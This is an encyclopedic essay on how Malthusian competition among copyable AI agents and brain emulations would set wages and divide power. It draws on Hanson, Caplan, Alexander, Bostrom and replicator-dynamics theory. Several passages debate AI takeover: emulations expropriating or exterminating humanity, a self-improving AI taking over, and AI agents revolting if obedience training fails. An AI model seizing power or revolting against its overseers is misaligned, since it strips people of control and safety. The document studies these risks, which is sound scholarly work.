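# Malthusian competition among copyable AI agents and the distribution of power

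## What Malthusian competition among copied AI agents means

In Malthusian competition, a population grows until its typical member earns only enough to subsist. It is named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the output that supports it. Economists and philosophers now apply his argument to artificial intelligence because anyone who has a trained AI model can run another copy for the price of hardware and electricity. If AI agents come to do much of the world's paid work, their numbers could rise until each one earns just enough to keep itself running. The effect on power is harder to predict. Power could stay divided among many competing kinds of agent, pass to whichever kind multiplies fastest, or rest with the people and companies that own the machines.

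### From farmland to software

In Malthus's model, a village lives on a fixed amount of farmland. After good harvests, families have more than they need, more children survive, and the village grows. Because everyone works the same fields, each additional worker adds less grain than the one before. Growth stops when one more worker would add only enough grain to feed that worker. A better plough increases the harvest, but the population then grows until people are no richer than before.

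Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes the Malthusian economy with the production function Y = A F(T, L), where output Y depends on technology A, land T and labour L. When technology is nearly stagnant and land is fixed, every increase in labour lowers its marginal product, the output that one more worker adds, until it equals subsistence. The Industrial Revolution broke this pattern because people could build more factories and machines, technology improved quickly, and population grew too slowly to keep up. Labour became the scarce input, and Korinek says its average return rose about 20-fold above subsistence.

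That escape depended on a biological delay. A child takes some two decades to raise and train, so output can outrun population for a long time. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what happens when the delay disappears. He was writing about emulations, which are human minds reproduced in software by copying the structure of particular brains, but the point holds for any worker that exists as a file. A copy, meaning a running instance made from the same stored mind or model as another, needs no upbringing or schooling and starts work with the original's skills. The number of copies can then grow as fast as factories make hardware and somebody pays for it. In a mailing-list post, *Re: overpopulation*, Hanson (1998) argued that once the possible growth rate is high enough, raising it further hardly changes the outcome.

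For the number of agents to grow, somebody still has to want the copies. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, lists several reasons why a population of digital minds could grow quickly, including economic demand, cheap duplication, the minds' own possible drive to replicate, and international coordination too weak to prevent the growth. Economic demand is enough for the argument that follows.

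### A worked example

Suppose a copy of an AI model costs $2 an hour to run, counting hardware, energy and upkeep. That $2 is its subsistence, the income that just keeps one copy running. The first copy takes the most valuable job available and adds $50 of value an hour. Each later copy takes a less valuable job, and copy number n adds 50/√n dollars an hour.

| Copies running | Hourly value added by the last copy | Hourly gain or loss on the last copy |
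|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | +$48.00 |
| 4 | $25.00 | +$23.00 |
| 25 | $10.00 | +$8.00 |
| 100 | $5.00 | +$3.00 |
| 625 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| 900 | $1.67 | −$0.33 |

As long as another copy adds more than $2, someone can profit by starting it. Copying therefore pays until 50/√n = 2, which gives √n = 25 and n = 625. If overly enthusiastic owners start 900 copies, the last ones lose money and their owners switch them off.

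Every copy earns the low wage, including the one in the $50 job. Copies are interchangeable, so an employer who loses that copy can replace it with another and leave only the least valuable job undone. No employer has a reason to pay any copy more than that job is worth, so all 625 earn $2. Better technology affects the copies as the plough affected the village. If the first copy adds $100 instead of $50, and the rest of the schedule doubles too, copying continues until there are 2,500 copies, and each still earns $2.

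Formal economic models of AI reach a similar conclusion. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), competition pushes the price of work that firms can measure and automate towards the marginal cost of the computing power it uses. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes this result to the loss of scarcity rents, the extra pay that workers command because nobody can quickly make more of them. In one of its numerical examples, six human coders face a market that would buy far more than they can produce, and each earns roughly six times what not working is worth to them. An AI model that anyone can copy without limit at a fixed computing cost earns no such premium.

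### What the result depends on

The 625-copy outcome assumes that copies are close substitutes both for one another and for copies of rival models. Instances of a single model are close substitutes for one another by construction, but less so in work that benefits from variety. Hanson noted that a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades because its members think alike.

Whether human workers are also close substitutes is more contested. In Restrepo's (2025) model, as summarised in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI can perform any human task given enough computing power, and human wages converge to the cost of the computation that would replace the worker. The summary itself adds that humans could keep physical tasks with very heavy computing requirements for a long time. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further. In remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 17*,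 a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he expects smart machines always to complement human labour and points to the gains from trade between them. Korinek answers such arguments by noting that horses and people still have comparative advantages, yet the combustion engine greatly reduced the value of a horse's work. Even if Cowen is right, only the humans escape the $2 wage, because the copies still compete with each other.

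Free entry is the assumption that anyone who sees a profit in one more copy can start one. A company that controlled all copying in the example would take into account that each new copy lowers the pay of the others. It would stop at about 156 copies, each earning $4, and collect about $312 an hour above running costs. Under free entry, competition would eliminate that profit. Hanson makes the assumption explicit in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on an economy of emulations. In a passage reprinted by Econlib, he assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing.

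Finally, other inputs must grow more slowly than the number of copies. The square-root rule represents the crowding that occurs as more copies share the same land, energy, equipment and customers. Suppose those inputs quadruple, which doubles the value of each copy. The 625th copy now adds $4, and copying resumes until there are 2,500 copies. If the other inputs always kept pace, the value of the last copy would never fall and the Malthusian outcome would never occur.

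AI labour could earn high wages for a while before they fall to subsistence. In Korinek's simplest picture of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work humans can, machines and ordinary capital both multiply without bound and there are no bottlenecks. He then lists what nobody can multiply indefinitely: land, energy, raw materials and ultimately matter itself. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes different limits at different times. Physical capital may be scarce at first, technical progress may keep wages up despite that scarcity, and land and energy limit growth in the long run. The subsistence prediction is therefore about where growth ends, and none of these arguments establishes how long high wages could last before then.

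### Selection without scarcity

Malthusian competition and natural selection are separable ideas, although Darwin came to the second through Malthus's essay. The difference matters for any claim about which AI agents will come to predominate.

Selection is change in a population's make-up because some inherited variants multiply faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of what it requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions:

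- Variation: the members of the population differ.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect survival and reproduction.
- Unequal multiplication: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.

The conditions don't require a particular mechanism. Lewontin allowed inheritance to be cultural as well as genetic, and the units that multiply to be populations as well as individuals. AI agents could meet all three conditions without any urge to reproduce, because models differ, a copy inherits everything from its original, and customers start more copies of the models they prefer. The unit to follow is then the lineage, which is an original mind or model and all its copies and modified descendants.

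Lewontin deliberately left scarcity off the list. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if they divide at different rates. Similarly, if one AI lineage doubles every 7 days and another every 10, each starting from a single copy and with profitable work for all, then after 70 days the faster one has 1,024 copies and the slower one 128. The faster lineage has grown from half the population to eight-ninths, even though every copy still earns far more than it costs to run. Scarcity can also occur without selection. If the 625 copies in the example are identical instances of one model, they live at subsistence but undergo no selection, because they do not vary.

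### Earnings, lineages and ownership

Discussions of a Malthusian AI economy often mix up three questions: what a typical agent earns, how many lineages survive, and who owns the scarce inputs. The $2 wage concerns only the first.

The wage does not determine the number of lineages, for example. The 625 copies might all descend from one model, or 25 might descend from each of 25 models, and the wage would be the same. The number depends on other facts, such as whether the lineages need the same limiting resource, which affects whether one displaces the rest. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes one way a single lineage could come to dominate. Unlike a human worker, a successful agent can take many jobs at once, so an agent with a large lead in reputation might monopolise the market. This is a conjecture about labour markets that barely exist yet, but it does not depend on whether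 the winner's copies earn $2 or $20.

The number of firms can also vary, even with the same wage and lineage. Imas and colleagues model firms staffed by copies of a single AI model, each costing 1 unit to run. They hold that cost fixed and vary coordination, a measure of how well output per worker holds up as a firm grows. When coordination is below 1, the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − coordination) − 1. At 0.78, the human average in their example, that is about seven copies, and AI production takes place in many small firms. Above 1, there is no best size, and in a large enough market one giant firm does all the producing. Imas and colleagues assume that every active firm only breaks even, including the giant, but a real firm in that position might well charge more.

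Together the 625 copies add about $2,430 an hour and cost $1,250 to run. The surplus of roughly $1,180 goes to whoever owns the limited inputs that the copies share. Those owners might be a few companies, a broad public of shareholders, a state, or in principle some of the AI agents themselves. In the Econlib passage, Hanson says copying should greatly reduce inequality of wages, though not necessarily of wealth. The economist Bryan Caplan, also on Econlib, describes a conversation in which he and Hanson agreed almost completely on a future where machines vastly outnumber people and earn only their subsistence, while people consume well above theirs. *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)*, a forum post, concludes that such competition would make humans enormously rich. Its optimism depends mostly on its central case, in which humans own all the capital and property rights hold.

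The number of AI lineages does not determine the number of independent political powers. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. A singleton can contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, so thousands of AI lineages could compete under one. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent powers persist and none can dictate to the rest. Such a world could have only one lineage, if rival governments each ran copies of the same model on their own hardware and under their own orders. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form,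 whereas *Superintelligence 17* names Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

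## Hanson's economy of copied human minds

Robin Hanson developed his economy of emulations from a short essay in 1994 to a 2016 book on its wages, cities, firms and politics. He assumed that engineers would learn to copy a human brain well before they could design an equally capable mind from scratch. The workers in his economy are therefore psychologically human, and every lineage of copies begins with a particular person. His argument about who holds power depends on this assumption much more than his argument about wages, which would mostly hold without it.

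### One lawyer, many copies

Hanson begins with an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with no spouse and no job, so she asks whether it would find life worth living on a contract lawyer's wages. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay it from its earnings. Most lawyers might still refuse. Those who accept have the same reason to accept again, and they go on making copies until pay falls to the lowest income they will tolerate. Even a few willing lawyers, if they cannot conspire to keep wages up, drive pay throughout the profession towards the lowest wage that any one of them will accept. Copies of that one person then make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

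Selection then changes what the typical worker wants. A copy starts with all of the original's values, whereas human parents pass theirs on slowly and unreliably. Lenders speed up the process by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. Hanson does not expect this to produce the poorest possible population, because the lineages that last are those that get the highest long-run return on everything they pay for, including training, new copies and leisure. They give up only the comforts that don't pay for themselves. An emulation who makes copies simply because she likes having them around will have more descendants at first, but her lineage earns a poor return and eventually falls behind in wealth and numbers.

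Wages fall, but total wealth rises because a larger workforce produces more and makes land, buildings and company shares more valuable. Hanson concluded that almost everyone could gain, including people who never became emulations, if they owned a variety of assets and did not depend on their wages.

### What a copy earns

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a rule for the wage in each type of job:

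wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + the premium that keeps two productive emulations competing for the job

Suppose hardware costs $2 an hour, training a tax lawyer costs $10 million, and each copy works 2,000 hours before it retires. If there are 1,000 copies, each has to earn back $10,000 of the training cost, which adds $5 an hour to the $2 for hardware. Training adds only half a cent an hour if there are a million copies.

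The rule includes a premium because a lineage with no rival could charge whatever employers would pay. A second lineage will train for the job only if it expects to recover the expense, which it can't do if both then cut their price to the cost of hardware. In 1994 Hanson compared this to software, which companies sell well above the cost of one more copy to pay for development. He thought some families of copies would decide centrally how many copies to make, to control the price. Wages therefore approach running costs only where at least two lineages can do a job and actually compete for it.

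In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to lie within roughly four times the cost of hardware and supporting utilities once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. In the example, that allows a wage of up to about $8. In a passage that Econlib reprints, he predicts that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, because lawyers would no longer cost more.

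### Why wages rise before they fall

Machines have so far mostly raised the value of human work. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model to show how this could be true for a long time and then stop. Output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input: if α is 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, U.

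While such machines cost more than they could earn, nobody builds them and U is zero. The human wage is then αY/H, which rises with output per person, so cheaper computers raise wages by raising output. But computer prices keep falling, and eventually a machine worker earns as much as ordinary computers bought for the same money. Investors then start building machine workers, and competition ties the wage for all labour to the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, wages fall about as fast.

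Growth accelerates at the same time. In Hanson's model the steady growth rate is

g = (a + αn + γc) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, n is the growth of the human population, and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. His example uses β = 0.5, a = 1%, n = 1.5% and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. When machines take over human jobs, the weight on human labour moves to computers.

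| What machines do | Weight on human labour (α) | Weight on computers (γ) | Annual growth | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assist human workers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Replace them, except in some human-only jobs | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Replace them in every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Falling computer prices now affect a much larger part of production. The economy can also use its own output to make labour, which reduces the divisor from 0.48 to 0.23, so each gain in output leads to more further growth. If some customers insist on human service, the middle row applies, and human wages can keep rising with output.

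Hanson also works out a gradual version, in which machines take over one type of job after another. He ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers and assumes that this advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, with output per person growing 22% a year and more than doubling overall. His equations imply that human wages would fall by about a quarter over the same period.

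The model's growth rates are less reliable than its prediction of the direction of wages. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, reducing the human weight from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. Because such small changes in the weight affect growth so much, the model can't predict how fast a real economy would grow. It also doesn't determine who would own the machines. Investors can recover the cost of a machine by owning it or by lending to a machine that works for itself, and the wage is the same either way.

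### A thousand clans and a few cities

Hanson's arguments about the distribution of power were looser. In 1994 he thought billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs. This would happen if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or if hardware were so cheap that the first emulations ran very fast and gained a long lead in experience. He concluded that delaying emulation technology would increase inequality, because hardware would be cheaper by the time the technology arrived.

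The book is less extreme. In it, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one original human. Emulations trust their clans more than people today trust their families, and clans borrow, bargain and take part in politics as units. Some buy stakes in the firms that employ their members. Firms are larger than today's, with higher market shares but lower markups. Humans at first own everything the new economy grows from, including its land and shares, and Hanson thinks they could keep substantial wealth and live on it like retirees.

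Political power is more concentrated than economic activity. Most emulations live in a few huge city-states because they gain from working close together and can use virtual offices to avoid the traffic that limits the size of human cities. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson allows for "perhaps even just one gigantic city". Strong central rulers also become more practical, because a ruler can run faster than everyone else and put copies of himself in the posts that require the most trust. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many firms and cities, with high lobbying costs.

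Hanson still expects many competing organisations, for several reasons. People differ in what they do best, so no single original is likely to win every trade. Work teams also need a variety of information and thinking styles. And he argued in 1994 that groups rarely seize power by force in a well-integrated society. For example, short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but blond people might be next, and some of the short people's best friends are tall. He therefore advised against segregating emulations or treating them as property. But part of the competition comes from his assumptions. He usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation, and told io9 that he does so because such cases are easier to analyse.

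### Why local laws might fail

A government could respond to falling wages with a minimum wage or a limit on copies. Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage could put places that adopt it at a competitive disadvantage, and that employers would be more eager to evade it with hidden copies the further it was above the market wage. Preventing this might take draconian enforcement. In 1994 he had made a similar point about banning emulations, arguing that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would allow them anyway. He concedes in the book that global coordination could limit copying, but only with strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

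This argument depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. Hanson's working assumption in the book is that it doubles every month. If two places start out equal and one holds back for a year, the other ends the year about 4,000 times as large. He expects the few places that welcome emulations early to dominate the world soon afterwards. So the competition that defeats local laws also concentrates power in whichever places grow first.

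On Econlib, Bryan Caplan called monthly economic doubling Hanson's craziest claim. He pointed to hundreds of possible bottlenecks, from natural resources to zoning rules, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. If he is right, local laws have a much better chance, because a place that grew at 4% a year while an initially equal rival grew at 8% would have about two-thirds of the rival's output after ten years.

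Hanson's arguments make much faster growth plausible, but they do little to establish that the economy would double every month. He cites the possibility that factories could reproduce their own equipment in a few weeks or months, and the size of the jumps in growth when farming and then industry began. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he replied that someone could have cited bottlenecks to rule out those earlier jumps too, and that people overcome obstacles when doing so might let one city or nation dominate the world.

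### Caplan: owners would copy the most obedient

Caplan's other main objection concerns who gets copied. He asks on Econlib why owners wouldn't choose the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. In another Econlib post (2016), he suggests that an owner might make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they can do, and then hold every later copy to that standard under threat of pain. He adds in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, that docile slaves are more profitable than rebellious ones because their owners spend less on coercion.

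If so, the thousand clans would supply the labour, but human owners would hold the power. Caplan says emulations would dominate their owners no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had never ruled out slavery, but that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong. He argued that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour, and that emulations would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with torture. He told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. In *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

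Caplan had estimated that at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong if owners enslaved docile copies, and Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan judged them 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63% from Caplan's notes and attributed half of that to Caplan's very literal reading of "robot-like". According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson thought docility mattered little for most of the book.

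Whether emulations are enslaved matters a great deal for the distribution of power, but Hanson discusses the question mainly in terms of productivity and profit. An owner may gain almost no money by enslaving a worker who would otherwise earn $2 an hour, but a ruler could still want to enslave emulations to get a million guards that never refuse an order. The need for consent protects the first people scanned but does little for a stolen copy, which is why Hanson expects most emulations to fear theft.

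Caplan also argues that if emulations are as human as Hanson claims, their human owners are in danger. Emulations run so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over that year would be around 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could give few guarantees. After the two debated in public, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

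### Alexander: competition would strip the mind

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, worries more about what competition would do to the workers than about who owns them. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argued that Malthusian competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another would remove everything that isn't directly productive, including love, art and hobbies. An agent that gave up some income on principle would lose ground to agents that didn't. He quotes Nick Bostrom's worry that consciousness might disappear too, leaving an economy full of advanced technology with nobody to benefit from it.

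Alexander's review of Hanson's book, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), describes how this might start. Employers could give every worker the equivalent of a stimulant with no bodily side effects. They could also control the part of the brain that produces pleasure, and Alexander considers a worker in that position worse off than a slave. Such workers would never want to think about anything except their task.

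In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and that love and sex help people form and keep the relationships their careers depend on. Evolution kept these traits because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thought it made more sense to repurpose them than to discard them. *The Age of Em* also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of adjustments to them.

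This answer is reasonable for the first emulations but weakens as engineers learn more, and Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances. His 1994 essay had already predicted that selection would eliminate "frills". If Alexander is right about the later stages, power could stay divided among a thousand clans and none of them would have much choice, because any clan that spent its wealth on something other than growth would shrink.

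### Bostrom: many powers could still become one

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a world in which several powers survive the arrival of machine intelligence, and he suggests that this division might not last. A second technological leap, such as the move from emulations to AI designed from scratch, might give one power a decisive lead. Copies that share goals might form larger organisations than humans can, since their members would have less reason to work against each other. Rival powers might also unite by treaty, because a common authority could prevent wars and restrain population growth.

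Hanson's best-known answer, quoted on Slate Star Codex, is that the idea of one AI rapidly improving itself and taking over the world looks like "a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander objected that this was ridicule. He argued that, without the villain and the secret lair, the scenario is only that some group builds an AI able to rewrite its own code and the AI then improves rapidly. He found this no stranger than a civilisation of emulations appearing within a year or two.

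Hanson's forecast and Bostrom's are easier to reconcile than this exchange suggests. Hanson expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two on the human calendar, and he says explicitly in his reply to Caplan that he can say little about what comes afterwards.

A multipolar economy of emulations could come first and a singleton later. This could happen even within the short period Hanson describes, because a few city-states with stronger rulers are already close to a singleton. If all emulations lived in one gigantic city under one strong ruler, that ruler would nearly be a singleton, without any sudden leap in technology.

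### Trained models instead of scanned brains

Hanson expected emulations to arrive before other AI could match people in most areas. He told io9 that this would take AI two to four centuries at the pace his former colleagues in the field reported. Companies now sell the work of trained AI models, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

Hanson's growth model applies to AI agents almost unchanged, since he wrote it for any machine that can replace a worker. So do the hardware and training terms of his wage rule, because developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over every copy they run. The need for consent does not apply, because a company that owns a model can start another thousand copies without finding a person willing to be copied.

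Hanson's estimate of the number of lineages is harder to apply to AI models. Billions of people could in principle supply a new emulation, whereas a new AI model needs a developer that can afford to train it. Hanson expected copies of a few dozen originals to fill almost every job if a new original cost far more than another copy, and AI models resemble that case. Trained models could therefore end up more concentrated than his thousand clans, unless many developers can afford to train good ones.

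Caplan's objection also becomes stronger for AI agents. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that emulations and general AI would differ only modestly in practice, because owners would select robot-like humans to copy. AI developers can try to train obedience directly instead of searching for an obedient person. If the training fails, some of Hanson's reasons for expecting peace would still apply. In a passage quoted on Econlib, he says emulations may be reluctant to seize human property if both groups rely on the same legal, financial and political systems. AI agents could rely on those systems too, and Hanson wrote in 1994 that an argument similar to his case for integrating emulations into society applies to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. He also counted on social ties between emulations and people, which are harder to assume for AI models.

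Hanson's reply to Alexander is also weaker for AI models. He could argue that engineers would leave most of an emulated mind alone because they didn't understand it, but developers can retrain an AI model extensively without fully understanding how it works. In 1994 he expected the era of emulations to end once people could build human-level AI at a competitive cost or substantially modify minds, and wrote that projecting beyond that point seemed particularly hard.

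## When one lineage displaces the rest and when several survive

Hanson expected about 1,000 clans of emulations to earn most wages, but trained AI models could end up with far fewer lineages. According to theory from ecology and the chemistry of self-copying molecules, the number of lineages that survive depends mainly on how a lineage's growth changes with its size and on whether rival lineages need the same resource.

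### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose two lineages start with equal numbers, and one grows at a continuous rate of 3% a day while the other grows at 2%. After t days, the faster lineage is e^(0.01t) times as large as the slower one. This ratio reaches 99 after ln(99)/0.01 days, or about 460 days. The slower lineage has grown almost 10,000-fold by then, but makes up only 1% of the population. In *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest*, the evolutionary biologist Szathmáry describes the inferior competitor as "diluted out".

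If hardware is fixed and the lineages can grow only at each other's expense, their ratio changes at the same speed, but the slower lineage must shrink from half of all copies to 1%.

Only the gap between the growth rates matters, so lineages growing at 30% and 29% a day would also take 460 days. A gap of a tenth of a percentage point would take ten times as long, or more than 12 years. A head start for the slower lineage only delays the result. If it begins with 99% of all copies, the faster lineage catches up after 460 days and has 99% after 919. AI developers often replace their models within months, so a lineage could easily lose a slight advantage before it had displaced the others.

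### Three growth laws

These calculations assume that a lineage's growth per copy doesn't depend on its size. In 1989 Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih studied what happens when it does. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, restate their model, in which lineage i has a share xᵢ of a population whose total size is constant:

dxᵢ/dt = kᵢxᵢ^p − xᵢ Σⱼ kⱼxⱼ^p

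The first term is growth, where the constant kᵢ measures how efficiently the lineage multiplies and the exponent p sets its growth law, or how its rate of increase depends on its current size. The second term removes copies from every lineage in proportion to its share, which keeps the total constant. If one lineage has twice the other's k, the long-run result depends on p as follows.

| p | Growth per copy as a lineage gets larger | Share of the faster lineage | Share of the slower lineage |
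|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Falls | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | Stays the same | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | Rises | 100% if the slower one starts below two-thirds | 100% if it starts above two-thirds |

When p is 1/2, growth per copy is k/√x. When the faster lineage has 80% of the copies and the slower one has 20%, growth per copy is 2/√0.8 for the faster lineage and 1/√0.2 for the slower one, both about 2.24. If the slower lineage falls below 20%, its copies multiply faster than its rival's and it recovers. Varga and Szathmáry proved that all competing types survive under this growth law.

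For any p below 1, long-run shares are proportional to k^(1/(1−p)), so the slower lineage's share shrinks as p approaches 1. A lineage with half its rival's k keeps 3% when p is 0.8 and only 0.1% when p is 0.9. When p is 0.99, the rival is ahead by a factor of 2^100. Szathmáry points out that this means extinction in a finite population, because a lineage can't survive with less than one individual.

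When p is 2, growth per copy is k times x, so size is itself an advantage. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012) show in *The monetary growth order* that the lineage with the larger product of efficiency and starting amount wins. If one lineage is half as efficient as the other, it must start with more than two-thirds of the population to win, because two-thirds times 1 equals one-third times 2. A newcomer with 1% of the population must be more than 99 times as efficient as the incumbent to win.

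Chemists have found growth with p near 1/2 in many self-copying molecules. A new strand tends to stick to the strand that served as its template, and neither can be copied until they separate. In *From Replicators to Reproducers*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997) argued that the first molecules of this kind would therefore have survived as a varied population.

There is less direct evidence for growth with p above 1. Theorists predict it for hypercycles, which are rings of molecules that help to copy one another. According to *Hypercycle*, a review of the idea, even a more efficient newcomer would be very unlikely to replace an established hypercycle. But no chemist had demonstrated such growth in an experiment when Sakref and Rivoire (2023) published *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry see a parallel in economics,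 citing Brian Arthur's work on increasing returns in knowledge-based firms.

An AI lineage could follow any of these laws. If its owner spends a constant share of profits on more copies and each copy is equally profitable, p is 1. If the lineage serves a limited market of its own, each copy makes the next less profitable and p is below 1. If a larger lineage brings in the money and data to train a better model, p could be above 1. The same lineage might move from one law to another, for example by growing faster than exponentially until it fills its market and then slowing.

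### Crowding one's own lineage

In a limited market, returns fall as copies multiply, and whether lineages coexist depends on whose copies cause the fall. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) compare two cases. If growth per copy is kᵢ/√xᵢ, where xᵢ is the number of copies of type i, each type's growth slows only with its own numbers, so a rare type has an advantage. If growth per copy is kᵢ/√(x₁ + x₂), the total slows both types equally, so a rare type has no advantage. The type with the higher k then displaces the other, although growth slows for both.

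Falling returns protect a lineage from displacement only if its own copies reduce its returns more than they reduce its rivals'. Copies of rival AI models that do the same work don't meet this condition. When thousands of copies from one lineage have taken the best-paid jobs, the first copy from another lineage faces the same low price for its work as they do.

Self-crowding does not always protect a rare lineage from extinction. In the simple power law it does whenever p is below 1, because growth per copy becomes infinite as a lineage becomes very rare. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, call this an artefact. They modelled the pairing of strands explicitly and found that a rare type grows at a finite rate, because its strands are too few to meet. It can enter a community only if that rate is higher than the rate at which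 the community's existing members are being replaced. The power law is therefore better as an illustration than as a forecast.

Kovács and colleagues also mixed self-crowding types with types that grow exponentially. At most one exponential type could persist, and any increase in the total population went entirely to that type. Sakref and Rivoire's simpler equations show how unequal the split can become. One example is a specialist with p = 1/2 whose rate constant is twice that of a generalist with p = 1.

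| Resource supplied | Specialist's population | Generalist's population |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 4 | 95 |

One unit of the resource remains unused in each row. Below a supply of 5, the specialist excludes the generalist. Above 5, the specialist stops growing and all additional supply goes to the generalist. If AI models behaved this way, many specialised lineages could survive while one general-purpose lineage filled almost every new data centre. The number of surviving lineages would then be a misleading measure of how power was divided.

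### One resource, one survivor

The competitive exclusion principle, the best-known rule about coexistence, holds that two species with identical needs cannot live together indefinitely. Ecologists usually credit it to Georgii Gause, who tested it on protozoa in the 1930s. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) gave it its usual name. In a line that Simha (2022) quotes, Hardin explained that the principle requires only that "every instance of apparent coexistence must be accounted for", not that nature be violent.

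David Tilman's R* rule predicts which species will displace the others when all of them depend on one resource. Each species has a minimum level of the resource, R*, at which its births balance its deaths. A species grows while the resource is above its R*, and that growth lowers the resource level. The species with the lowest R* eventually reduces the resource to a level at which every other species declines.

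When AI agents compete for hardware, the rule implies that the lineage that can pay the highest rent and still break even wins. Suppose 625 machines all do one kind of work, and the least valuable job is worth $2.00 an hour when a copy from lineage A does it and $1.98 when a copy from lineage B does. Competition among A's users raises the cost of running a copy to $2.00 an hour. Every copy of B then loses at least two cents an hour, and machines pass to A until B has none. A 1% advantage is enough for A to displace B, although this may take a long time.

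This assumes machines go to the highest bidder. A company that owns its machines can keep running B if it gives up the extra two cents an hour it could have earned by running A or renting the machines out.

Now suppose there are two kinds of work, coding and legal drafting. Both have diminishing returns, and a different lineage is better at each. The table shows the hourly value that the nth copy adds in each kind of work.

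| | Coding | Legal drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage A | $100/√n | $40/√n |
| Lineage B | $80/√n | $50/√n |

With 3,125 machines, A runs 2,500 copies in coding and B runs 625 in legal drafting. The last copy in each field adds $2.00. A copy of A moved to legal drafting would add only $1.60, as would a copy of B moved to coding, which is too little to cover the going rate for a machine. Both lineages therefore survive, A with 80% of the machines and B with 20%. The growth model with p = 1/2 gives the same shares, because the return on an additional copy in each field is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies there.

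Both conditions are necessary. If returns in coding didn't fall, every machine would go to coding and B would disappear. And if a new version of A added $51/√n in legal drafting, its copies could pay $2.04 to do work in which B's copies are worth $2.00. B would lose its whole market, even though it lost none of it when A improved from $40 to $50. Developers of general-purpose models try to improve them at many kinds of work at once, so a single release could displace several specialised lineages.

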